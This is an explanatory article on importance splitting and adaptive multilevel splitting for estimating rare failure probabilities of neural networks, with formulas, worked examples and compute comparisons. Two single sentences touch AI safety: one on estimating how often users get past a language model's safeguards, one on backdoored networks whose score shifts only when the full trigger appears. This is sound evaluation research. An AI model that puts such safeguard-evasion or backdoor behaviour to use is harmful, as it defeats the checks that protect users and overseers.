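# Estimating rare neural network failures with importance splitting

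## Why rare failures are hard to count, and what splitting does

Importance splitting is a simulation method for estimating very small probabilities. It breaks an event that almost never happens into a series of steps that each happen fairly often, estimates the probability of each step given the one before it, and multiplies the results. Physicists devised it around 1950 to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate how often a neural network fails on random inputs when failures are too rare to show up in ordinary testing.

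Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits correctly reads one image as a 7. We make many copies of the image, adding a little fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and the network reads nearly all of them as 7 but about one in a million as 1. That share is the failure probability, p, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the network fail in a stated way. Here the distribution is uniform noise around one image, and a failure is any label other than 7. Changing the noise range or the definition of failure gives a different p for the same network.

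Even a failure rate of one in a million would cause about a hundred failures a day in a system that handles a hundred million inputs a day.

### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious way to measure p is to draw N noisy copies independently, run the network on each, and divide the number of failures by N. This is plain Monte Carlo. Its estimate is right on average, whatever p is, but it scatters. The variance is p(1 − p)/N, so the relative error (the standard deviation divided by p itself) is

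√((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np),

which, as L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, point out, grows without limit as p shrinks. Np is the number of failures the tester can expect to see, so the formula is really about failures and only indirectly about samples. An error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, collecting 100 failures takes about 10⁸ samples.

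In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for p = 10⁻⁵ and get 10⁷ forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network on one input). They call that budget prohibitive for an image classifier and entirely infeasible for conversations with a language model. This is too pessimistic for a small classifier, since even 10⁸ samples take less than three hours at 10,000 images a second. But the same machine would need almost four months at p = 10⁻⁹, and a language model that produces one response a second would need about three years for 10⁸ samples. The failure probability at which plain Monte Carlo stops being practical therefore depends on how long each run takes. In *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, Cérou and Guyader (2007) put the limit at 10⁻⁹. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) simulates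 whole histories of a wireless network and puts it near 10⁻⁶.

A test with no failures gives only a loose upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million clean samples therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The same result is consistent with p being 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² or zero, so it can't be used to rank two networks that both had no failures.

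### The splitting identity

Plain Monte Carlo records only whether each input failed, so it discards information about near misses. A classifier computes a number for each class before it outputs a label, and the tester can take the largest number among the wrong classes and subtract the number for 7. This difference is negative while the network is right and reaches zero at the point of failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference. It is an example of a score, which is a number that rises as an input gets closer to failure and crosses a fixed threshold when failure occurs.

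Now place some intermediate thresholds, or levels, L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, with the last one at the failure threshold. Any input that reaches a level has also reached every level below it. The events are nested, and the definition of conditional probability gives, for the score S of a random input,

p = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₖ | S ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

This is the splitting identity, and it holds exactly wherever the levels lie. If the levels happen to make each of six factors equal to 0.1, then

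0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶,

and the tester has six easy measurements to make in place of one hopeless one.

Splitting needs far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) gives a standard approximation for the relative variance with M samples at each level. It treats the levels as independent and adds up their relative variances, (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM), where pₖ is now the factor for level k. For p = 10⁻⁶, six factors of 0.1 give a total of 54/M. A 10% error requires a total of 0.01, so M is 5,400 and the run uses 32,400 samples, against 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo. At p = 10⁻¹², with twelve levels, splitting needs about 130,000 samples and plain Monte Carlo needs 10¹⁴. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin consider p = 10⁻²⁰, with twenty levels and 1,000 runs at each. The variance is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴¹, compared with 10⁻²³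 for 1,000 runs of plain Monte Carlo.

These calculations make the method look better than it is in practice, as L'Ecuyer and colleagues say of their own. They assume equal factors, which are hard to arrange, and independent estimates, which a real run does not produce because it builds each batch of samples from the previous one. To estimate the second factor, the tester needs noisy images that already score above L₁, and there is no direct way to draw those. Splitting makes them from the first batch. It discards the images that scored too low and copies the rest until the population is back to full size. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any step that would take it below L₁. These samples are called particles. Every attempted move requires another run of the network, and a copy tends to resemble its parent, so a real run needs more than 32,400 forward passes, or is less accurate,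 or both. Still, the number of passes could grow a thousandfold and remain below a hundred million.

### The alternative: importance sampling

In the other classical remedy, importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution under which failures are common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Kahn and Mann (1957) explain both methods in *Monte Carlo*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, using the example of estimating the chance of throwing a total of three with two dice, which is 1/18. For importance sampling, the tester loads the dice so that one and two each come up a third of the time. A total of three then turns up in 2/9 of throws, four times the true rate, so the tester counts each success as a quarter. The percentage error falls by slightly more than half for the same number of throws.

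Splitting leaves the dice fair. The tester throws them one at a time and stops if the first die shows three or more, because the total can no longer be three. If the first die shows a one or a two, a total of three is still possible, so the tester can throw the second die several times and divide the weight among those branches.

Importance sampling can be better than splitting by any margin. Kahn and Mann describe a way of loading two dice, with the second die's bias dependent on the first die's result, so that every throw succeeds and the estimate has no error. They note that working out this perfect bias takes at least as much computation as the original problem. An imperfect bias can give bad results. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) warn in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that importance sampling used improperly is liable to do worse than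 plain simulation. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, single out the case where the rare event has two or more most likely ways of happening. This could apply to a neural network, which may well have several separate regions of failing inputs.

Importance sampling is also difficult for images because they have many dimensions. With independent noise on each pixel, a sample's weight is the product of the density ratios between the two distributions at every pixel. If that ratio is only 1.05 at each of 784 pixels, the weight is about 4 × 10¹⁶, and a single sample can dominate the estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected methods that rely on importance sampling because they scale poorly with dimension.

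That judgement may not last. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) presents a version of importance sampling that first searches for the failing regions, then constrains the sampling distribution so that the variance of the estimate stays finite. In experiments on Gaussian inputs, it often beat subset simulation (a form of splitting), particularly in high dimensions and when there were several failing regions. A more lasting advantage of splitting is that it needs no alternative distribution, though it does need a score, and a poor score can spoil a run just as a poor distribution can.

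### Where the method came from, and what people call it

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the method in 1951 for particle transmission. In their version, a simulated particle splits in two when it crosses into a more important region, such as a deeper layer of a shield. Each new particle has half the original's weight, and the simulation follows the two separately. Kahn and Mann credit the idea, and the name "splitting", to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. The method later spread to telecommunications and to air traffic, where engineers used it to estimate the chance that two aircraft come too close to each other.

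In all of these problems, something unfolds over time. Two copies of a particle halfway through a shield will take different paths because the rest of their motion is random. A noisy image does not change over time, so two copies of it remain identical and the network gives both the same score. Structural engineers had the same problem and found a way around it. In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, Au and Beck (2001) estimated the probability that a five-story building fails in an uncertain earthquake. They wrote it as a product of conditional probabilities and generated the samples for each level with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes with an accept-or-reject rule that preserves the intended distribution. Tests on neural networks take their random moves from this line of work.

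Cérou and Guyader pointed out in 2007 that choosing the levels in advance takes knowledge of the system that the tester often lacks. They instead set each level during the run from the scores of the current particles, for instance at the score that the best tenth of them exceed. This is adaptive multilevel splitting, or AMLS. Arnaud Guyader, Nicolas Hengartner and Eric Matzner-Løber developed it further in 2011, and Webb and colleagues built on that version to apply the method to neural networks. An engineer usually knows that a building can collapse, but a network may have no failing input within the noise range, in which case the original algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Guyader and Rousset, 2019) gives a fuller history. The newest applications are to language models. Wang and colleagues use subset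 simulation to estimate how often users get past a model's safeguards, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a form of adaptive splitting that works on a model's internal activations.

Importance splitting is also called multilevel splitting, and Cérou and Guyader treat subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for one method. They place it within sequential Monte Carlo, a wider family of methods that reweight, copy and move a population of samples to carry it through a series of distributions. In splitting, each distribution is the input distribution restricted to inputs that score above the current level.

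Many authors, including López and Azarbahram, shorten sequential Monte Carlo to SMC. Wang and colleagues use SMC for "simple Monte Carlo", meaning plain Monte Carlo, so SMC is the remedy in the first paper and the computationally demanding baseline in the second. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), SMC stands for statistical model checking, which means simulating a formal model of a system many times to estimate the probability that the system has some property. That field also uses importance splitting, so context doesn't always show which meaning an author intends.

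### Whether failures exist, and how much probability they carry

A tester might ask whether any noisy copy of the 7, within the permitted range of noise, gets the wrong label. This is the usual question in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the desired property, local robustness, as

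for all x, ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ δ implies f(x₀) = f(x),

where x₀ is the original image, f the network and δ the permitted distance. A single counterexample refutes it. (Verification papers call the problem "satisfiable", or SAT, when a counterexample exists, so SAT is the bad result.) The failure probability p answers a different question, namely how much of the input distribution the counterexamples take up.

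The two answers can differ greatly. If no input fails, p is zero. If some input inside the noise range pushes the score clearly past the threshold, then inputs very close to it fail too, because the score varies continuously, and p is above zero. But p may still be tiny. Even a failing region half as wide as the noise range in each of 784 pixels fills only (1/2)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the total volume. A deliberate search may well find such a region, even though random noise will almost never land in it.

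Webb and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of failure rather than ask whether any failing input exists. A network that steers a car will almost certainly have some failing inputs, so knowing that they exist doesn't help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Proving that none exist also takes too much computation for many of the networks in use. Mangal and colleagues add that a violation at some highly unlikely input may be acceptable when nobody is trying to cause a failure. They would require good behavior only with probability at least 1 − ε over random pairs of nearby inputs. Both arguments depend on the inputs being random. If an adversary can choose the input, even a very unlikely failing input matters, so we again need to know whether one exists.

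In verification, a test is sound if it never passes a network that violates the property, and complete if it passes every network that satisfies it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a test that fails every network is sound and a test that passes every network is complete.

Suppose the property is that no failing input exists, and the tester fails a network only when a splitting run finds a failing input. This test is complete, meaning that it never fails a robust network, because a robust network has no failing inputs to find. Anyone can check a failing verdict by running the network on the input that was found and looking at the label. The test is not sound, because a run can miss failing inputs and pass a network that has them. As Webb and colleagues put it, a violation is a formal guarantee, but the absence of one is only a statistical estimate. If the property is instead that p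 lies below some limit, the test is not complete either. Finding a failing input doesn't show that p exceeds the limit, and an error in the estimate of p can make the test fail a network that satisfies the property or pass one that doesn't.

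## Defining the test: the inputs, the failure and the score

Before a splitting run, the tester must choose the distribution that supplies the inputs, the event that counts as a failure, and the score that ranks inputs that don't cause a failure. The distribution and the event determine the failure probability p. The score doesn't change p, but a bad score can make p impossible to estimate.

### Noise around one input

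Most published tests start from one input that the network classifies correctly and add random noise to it. Uniform L∞ noise changes each pixel independently by an amount between −ε and ε. The noisy images fill a cube around the original, called an L∞ ball because the L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. Uniform L2 noise makes every image within a straight-line distance r of the original equally likely. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each pixel, with no limit on its size.

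The choice of noise model should depend on the source of the errors. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, give the example of a car's camera, which needs a higher ISO setting at night and so produces noisier pictures. Gaussian noise is a common model for such errors. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, treat the rounding of pixel values as uniform L∞ noise of half a rounding step. For "salt and pepper" noise, which changes a few pixels a lot, they use the L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

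These choices can change p by many orders of magnitude. For example, the image of a 7 has 784 pixels, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the score is a linear function of the pixels, every pixel influences it equally, and the nearest failing image is a straight-line distance of 0.274 away. The failure probability is then easy to calculate.

| Noise | Size | p |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform L∞ | ε = 0.1 | about 10⁻⁶ |
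| Uniform L∞ | ε = 0.05 | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | about 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Uniform L2 | r = 0.1 | 0 |
| Uniform L2 | r = 2.8 | about 3 × 10⁻³ |

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the failing region matters here, and it is close to normally distributed. Its standard deviation is 0.1 for the Gaussian and 0.1/√3, or 0.058, for L∞ noise of the same nominal size. Failure is therefore 2.7 standard deviations away under the Gaussian and 4.7 under L∞ noise. The L2 ball of radius 0.1 contains no failing image, because r limits the change to the whole image while ε limits the change to each pixel. A result such as "p = 10⁻⁶ at noise level 0.1" therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester also names the distribution.

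Real networks are not linear, but a linear approximation can still predict how much noise makes them fail. Franceschi and colleagues assumed only that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. They deduced that, to change the label, random noise typically has to be longer than the shortest perturbation that does so by a factor on the order of √d, where d is the number of input dimensions (√784 is 28). Their theory gave good predictions of how much noise made VGG-19, a large image classifier, fail 1.5% of the time on each of 200 photographs. At a failure rate of 10⁻²¹, however, a slight curve in the boundary could change the answer enormously, so testers need a simulation instead of this approximation.

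Pixel noise also leaves out most other ways an image can change. If a camera tilts, the network may fail on a slightly rotated 7, but independent noise has essentially no chance of producing a clean rotation. Webb and colleagues point out that failing inputs can even lie in a set that has probability zero under the input distribution.

### From one input to all of them

A test around one image measures local robustness, and a different image of a 7 will have a different p. Global robustness concerns all the inputs that the network might receive. In its strict form, which Mangal and colleagues write as

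for all x, x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies f(x) = f(x′),

no useful classifier can satisfy it if inputs vary continuously. Wherever the label changes from 7 to 1, there are two almost identical images on either side of the change.

A global failure probability is more practical. The tester draws an image at random from a test set, adds noise, and checks the label. Estimating this probability rarely requires splitting because, as Tit and colleagues observe, a few fragile inputs account for most of it. If 999 images have p = 10⁻¹² and one has p = 0.01, the average is 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the one fragile image.

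Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by keeping the local values separate and reporting the share of inputs whose local p is below a threshold t. Images of uniformly random pixels would hardly ever look like anything, so they got realistic inputs from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. For the classifier they tested under L∞ noise, p was below 10⁻⁵ for about 95% of characters, below 10⁻¹⁰ for 86%, and below 10⁻¹⁵ for 74%.

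Splitting on all 800 characters would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues ran it on 60, then fitted a line that predicts p from the mean and spread of 200 ordinary scores around each character. The 74% therefore depends mostly on the fitted line. It is consistent with the result from splitting alone on 70 characters, which was 76% with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

### What counts as a failure

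Defining a failure as a change of label requires a reference label to compare against. Li and colleagues distinguish three: the true label of the noisy image, the true label of the original, and the label that the network gave the original. All three agree if the network labels the original correctly and the noise is too weak to change the true label, for example by making a 7 look like a 1 to a person.

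Suppose instead that the network already misreads the original 7 as a 1. If the reference is the original's true label, the starting image is already a failure and p is close to 1 for weak noise. If the reference is the network's own first answer, a noisy copy that the network correctly labels 7 counts as a failure. Testers usually avoid both problems by starting only from correctly classified images. The noisy image's own true label would be the most accurate reference, but someone would have to label every sample.

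Failure can also mean breaking a rule that has nothing to do with noise. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks were the case study for *Reluplex* (2017), a program that verifies neural networks. Each network takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn left or right. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) describes 45 of these networks, which together compress a two-gigabyte lookup table, and tests each against five rules.

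Each rule covers a region of possible encounters and restricts what the network may advise there. For example, a rule might forbid "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is close and directly ahead. If the network recommends the action with the highest output, the score for this rule is the output for "clear of conflict" minus the highest of the other four outputs.

A rule that covers a whole region has no original input to add noise to, so the obvious choice is to sample inputs uniformly from that region. Webb and colleagues did this with 500 rules for a small network that predicts car collisions. The resulting p is the share of the region's volume where the network breaks the rule. For aircraft, this isn't an accident rate, because real aircraft do not meet at uniformly random angles and speeds. Estimating an accident rate would require a distribution of real encounters.

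### The score

For a changed label, the usual score is the difference between class outputs introduced earlier, known as the logit margin. Logits are the raw outputs, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and c is the reference label, the margin is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)],

and the network fails when s(x) ≥ 0. Suppose the original image has a logit of 12 for 7 and its strongest rival is 1, with a logit of 4. The score is −8. A noisy copy with logits of 9 and 6.5 scores −2.5 and is closer to failing, although the network still labels it 7. Researchers still define failure by this margin, for instance in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

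A tester who cares only about 7s that the network labels 1 needs a different score, the logit for 1 minus the largest other logit. Subtracting only the logit for 7 would be wrong, because the logit for 1 could exceed it while the network labels the image 9.

The simplest score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, but splitting has no advantage with this score. If p is one in a million and the run starts with 10,000 particles, almost certainly all of them score 0, so there is no best tenth to copy. The only level above 0 is failure itself, so the product of conditional probabilities has only one factor, p, and the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

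Scoring with probabilities instead of logits can cause a milder version of the same problem. A classifier usually converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, fᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the tester could use the difference between two probabilities as the score. With two classes, this difference is tanh(s/2), which increases with s. An adaptive run uses only the ranking of the particles, so in exact arithmetic either score would give the same run.

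In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, the difference in probabilities rounds to exactly −1 for every logit margin below about −17. Noisy images with margins of −20 and −30 therefore tie, and the run can't favor the first, which is closer to failure. The curve is also nearly flat there (its slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at s = −20), which is bad for any method that uses gradients to move particles toward failure. Tit and colleagues allowed either probabilities or logits in 2021, but logits are the safer choice. A tester who has only the probabilities can usually recover the logit difference as ln(fᵢ/f_c), unless the software has already rounded the smaller probability to zero.

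A smooth score may still be a poor guide. For example, the margin of a network with a backdoor might not change until the whole trigger is present. Some language model failures have no ready-made margin, so researchers train a second model to supply the score.

### One sampler for many distributions

Splitting has to move its particles at random without changing the input distribution. A rule for moving particles under Gaussian noise doesn't work unchanged inside a cube with hard walls. In 2021 Tit and colleagues borrowed a method from reliability engineering that avoids the need for a separate sampler for each distribution.

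Each particle is now a vector G of independent standard normal numbers rather than an image, and a fixed function T turns G into an input. To score a particle, the program computes T(G), feeds it to the network and returns s(T(G)). If T(G) has the intended input distribution, the probability that s(T(G)) ≥ 0 is exactly p. The sampler always works with a standard Gaussian, and changing the noise means changing T.

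For an original image x₀ with n pixels, the three common cases are:

- Gaussian noise: T(G) = x₀ + σG
- Uniform L∞ ball: T(G) = x₀ + ε(2Φ(G) − 1), applied to each pixel separately
- Uniform L2 ball: T(G) = x₀ + r(G₁, …, Gₙ)/‖G‖, where G has n + 2 coordinates

In the L∞ formula, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, meaning that Φ(g) is the probability of a value below g. Applying it to a normal number gives a number uniform between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula stretches that to the range from −ε to ε. (The 2021 paper prints Φ⁻¹ here by mistake. The 2023 paper by Tit and colleagues has the correct formula.)

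The L2 formula includes two extra coordinates so that the sampled points fill the ball uniformly. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so dividing an n-dimensional one by its length and multiplying by r gives a uniformly random point on the surface of the ball. To fill the interior, the point also needs a random distance from the center. Volume grows as the nth power of the radius, so this distance must be rU^(1/n), with U uniform between 0 and 1. *Efficiently sampling vectors and coordinates from the n-sphere and n-ball* (Voelker, Gosmann and Stewart, 2017) gives a short proof that two extra coordinates in the denominator produce this distribution. The squared length of the first n coordinates, divided by the squared length of all n + 2, follows a Beta(n/2, 1) distribution, so the (n/2)th power of this ratio is uniform. For a 784-pixel image, half of all draws land in the outermost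 0.1% of the radius, so uniform L2 noise has nearly constant length.

A more general theorem, from *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓₚⁿ-ball* (Barthe, Guédon and colleagues, 2005), also covers the L1 ball. The program draws n numbers with density proportional to exp(−|t|) and one exponential random number, then divides each of the n numbers by the sum of their absolute values plus the exponential number. It can compute each of the n + 1 random numbers from a standard normal number, so the same sampler works.

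### Preprocessing, rounding and what to report

Even when the distribution is named, details of the code can change p. Many image classifiers normalize their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.3 for a common set of handwritten digits. If the tester adds L∞ noise of 0.1 after normalization, the noise is about 0.03 on the original scale. In the linear example above, this mistake would reduce the failure probability from one in a million to below 10⁻⁵⁰.

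Noise on a black background makes about half of the pixels negative. Ordinary image files can't store negative values, so software often clips them to zero. This makes the background brighter on average, and the distribution is no longer uniform.

Image files also store each color as a whole number, usually with 256 levels, so a realistic test might round each noisy image before the network sees it. If ε is less than half a step (about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1), every noisy copy rounds back to the original and p is zero. With larger noise, rounding turns the score into a step function, so a very small move of a particle may not change the score. Franceschi and colleagues found that VGG-19 kept its label for most photographs even at 3 bits, or eight levels. This is reassuring for typical images, but it isn't evidence about failures as rare as one in a billion.

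For anyone else to reproduce or compare an estimate of p, the report has to state:

- the input distribution, with the starting input or the way of sampling starting inputs
- the radius or standard deviation, and the scale it refers to
- the event that counts as a failure, including the reference label or the exact rule
- the score, and whether it uses logits or probabilities
- every preprocessing step, and whether the noise comes before or after it
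- whether the test clips or rounds the noisy inputs, and to what values

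## Running multilevel splitting step by step

The usual procedure for neural networks is the version of adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS) that Webb and colleagues published in 2018. The tester first chooses four numbers: the number of particles N, the survival fraction ρ, the number of Markov chain moves M that each particle makes at every level, and a small probability P_min at which the run stops early.

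1. Draw N particles independently from the input distribution and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Score every particle and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Set the level L to the score of the particle at position ρN in the ranking, or to 0 if that score is above 0.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles that score L or higher.
5. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
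6. Replace the whole population with N copies, picked at random with replacement from the particles that scored L or higher.
7. Apply M Markov chain moves to each copy. Each move tries a small random change, and the program rejects any change that takes the score below L.
8. If L is 0, stop and return the running estimate and the particles, all of which are now failing inputs. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

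With 10,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the level is the 1,000th highest score. The share in step 4 is exactly 0.1 at every level before the last, unless some scores tie. At the last level, it can be anything from 0.1 to 1. If p is 3 × 10⁻⁶, for example, an ideal run has five levels with a share of 0.1 and a sixth with a share of 0.3.

### A linear example

It helps to follow the algorithm on a problem with a known answer. Take the linear classifier from the previous section and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.058 to each pixel. The nearest failing image is then 4.753 standard deviations away. If x is the vector of standard normal numbers that generates the noise, and u is the vector of length 1 that points straight at the failing region, we can write the score as

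s(x) = u·x − 4.753.

u·x follows a standard normal distribution for any number of pixels. It exceeds 4.753 with probability 10⁻⁶, so p = 10⁻⁶. With ρ = 0.1, the ideal levels are the values that u·x exceeds with probability 0.1, 0.01 and so on.

| Level | u·x | Score | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −3.47 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.33 | −2.43 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.09 | −1.66 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.72 | −1.03 | 10⁻⁴ |
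| 5 | 4.26 | −0.49 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The levels get closer together because the normal distribution thins out faster and faster in its tail. If the six levels were evenly spaced, about 0.79 apart, the first share would be 21% and the last only 2.7%, so the last estimate would be based on far fewer survivors. López and Azarbahram still prefer fixed levels for wireless networks, where each level can represent a recognizable stage such as degraded service. An image classifier's intermediate scores rarely have such meaning, so setting the levels during the run loses little.

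A real run only approximates the table. With 10,000 particles, the first level will typically be within about 0.02 of 1.28, and errors in earlier levels carry over to later ones. By the sixth round, the top-tenth score may be slightly above or below 0. If it is above, the run sets the level to 0 and finishes with just over a tenth of the particles failing. If it is below, the run needs a seventh round, in which nearly all the particles fail.

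### One level with ten particles

Ten particles are too few for a useful estimate, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. With ρ = 0.1 only one of them would survive, so let ρ be 0.3. Suppose the first ten draws have these values of u·x:

1.62, 0.94, 0.71, 0.38, 0.11, −0.07, −0.45, −0.66, −1.08, −1.53.

The third highest is 0.71, so this becomes the first level (a score of −4.04). Three of the ten particles are at or above it, so the running estimate is 0.3. The true probability of exceeding 0.71 is 0.24.

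The program now picks ten copies at random from the three survivors. Say it gets four copies of 1.62, three of 0.94 and three of 0.71. These ten particles have only three distinct values, so they would be a poor sample for estimating the next share. The moves spread them out. If a move takes a copy from 0.94 to 1.20, the program accepts it. If a move would take a copy from 0.71 to 0.55, the program rejects it, and the copy stays at 0.71 until its next attempt. After M attempts each, the particles might be at

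2.05, 1.71, 1.46, 1.33, 1.18, 1.02, 0.95, 0.88, 0.79, 0.73.

The third highest is now 1.46, which becomes the second level, and the running estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The true probability is 0.07. At this rate, the run needs twelve levels to reach 10⁻⁶, eleven with a share of 0.3 and a last one of about 0.56.

The program uses only the score of each particle, not u, so the same steps work on a network whose failing region nobody can describe.

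### When there may be nothing to find

Now suppose the noise is bounded and can never push u·x above 4.5, so p is zero. Without step 5, the levels would keep rising toward 4.5 in smaller and smaller steps, and the run would never end. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that an ideal run is certain to finish if p is above zero, but a tester usually can't know in advance whether p is zero.

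P_min solves this problem. The run stops and returns zero once the running estimate drops below P_min. The estimate can only fall, so its final value would also have been below P_min. A result of zero does not mean that p is zero, or even that p is below P_min, since the estimate could be wrong.

A lower P_min makes a result of zero more informative but takes longer to reach. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set it to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels at ρ = 0.1. The program adds logarithms instead of multiplying shares, because 32-bit arithmetic would round a number this small to zero. The most robust networks need the full number of levels, because a run that finds no failures always continues down to P_min.

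The estimates can distinguish among networks that hardly ever fail. One experiment followed a small digit classifier through training meant to protect it against L∞ noise of up to 0.1. The classifier was already mostly robust to noise of that size. Over 50 test images, the median failure probability under noise of 0.2 fell during training, but robustness to noise of 0.3 began to worsen after about 20 passes through the training data. A test that reported only whether any failures exist could easily miss both trends.

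When the published algorithm stops at P_min, it returns an empty list of failing inputs, even if it has found some. In the linear example with P_min = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the running estimate reaches 10⁻⁵ at the fifth level and the run returns zero, although about 100 of the 10,000 particles it has just scored already fail. A program should save every failing input as soon as it appears.

P_min also doesn't protect against ties. If all the particles have the same score, they all survive, so the share of survivors is 1 and the running estimate doesn't fall. The run can then go on forever, for example when the score uses probabilities that have all rounded to the same value. Bréhier and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that scores vary continuously. In practice, the program should also limit the number of levels.

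### Counting the network calls

Every attempted move requires one network call (a forward pass), which also supplies the score for the next ranking. Apart from the first N calls, the cost of a run is therefore

levels × N × M.

For their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1. At these settings, the linear example takes 6 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 6 × 10⁷ calls. A tester who wants only the estimate can make a sixth fewer calls by skipping the moves after the last level, which just make the failing inputs more varied.

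The table below compares this amount of computation with the number of samples plain Monte Carlo would need for the same relative error. It uses the earlier approximation for independent levels, which makes splitting look somewhat better than it is.

| p | Levels | Calls for splitting | Calls for plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 6 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ |
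| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 9 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹³ |

When the failure probability p is one in a million, splitting with 1,000 moves needs only about three times less compute than plain Monte Carlo, and when p is one in a thousand it needs far more. The two methods need the same amount of compute at p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶, or at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ if splitting uses 100 moves. Splitting's advantage grows quickly as p falls further, because making p a thousand times smaller adds only three levels. It makes sense to run a modest plain Monte Carlo test first and use splitting only if that test finds few failures or none.

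The first experiment used the 500 car-collision rules mentioned earlier, for a network with six inputs. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the rules can be broken. A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples took about 3 minutes and still found no failure for 8 of the 172 rules. Splitting found failures for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328.

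### Choosing ρ, N and M

In theory, a larger survival fraction reduces the error for a given number of particles, but it also adds levels, and the two effects nearly cancel. For p = 10⁻⁶, a target error of 10% and 1,000 moves, the same approximation gives the following compute requirements.

| ρ | Levels | Particles needed | Network calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5,400 | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.0 × 10⁷ |
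| 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 | 4.0 × 10⁷ |

The three values of ρ take similar amounts of computation, but they differ in accuracy. Webb and colleagues tested all three on the car-collision rules with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, for which 10¹⁰ plain samples gave a reliable answer. At larger values of ρ the estimates were biased, meaning that they were wrong on average, and the bias was worse for rarer failures. The differences between values of ρ were small compared with the differences between rules, but they were large enough that Webb and colleagues chose 0.1.

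Bréhier and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased whatever share of the particles survives, which seems to contradict this result. But their proof assumes that each replacement particle is an independent draw from above the current level. Real replacements start as copies and move a limited number of times, so they still resemble their parents. A run with ρ = 0.5 repeats this imperfect step 20 times to reach 10⁻⁶, compared with 6 times for ρ = 0.1, so errors have more chances to build up. This is probably why the estimates were about the same for M = 100, 250 and 1,000 moves with ρ = 0.1, but clearly improved with more moves when ρ was 0.25 or 0.5.

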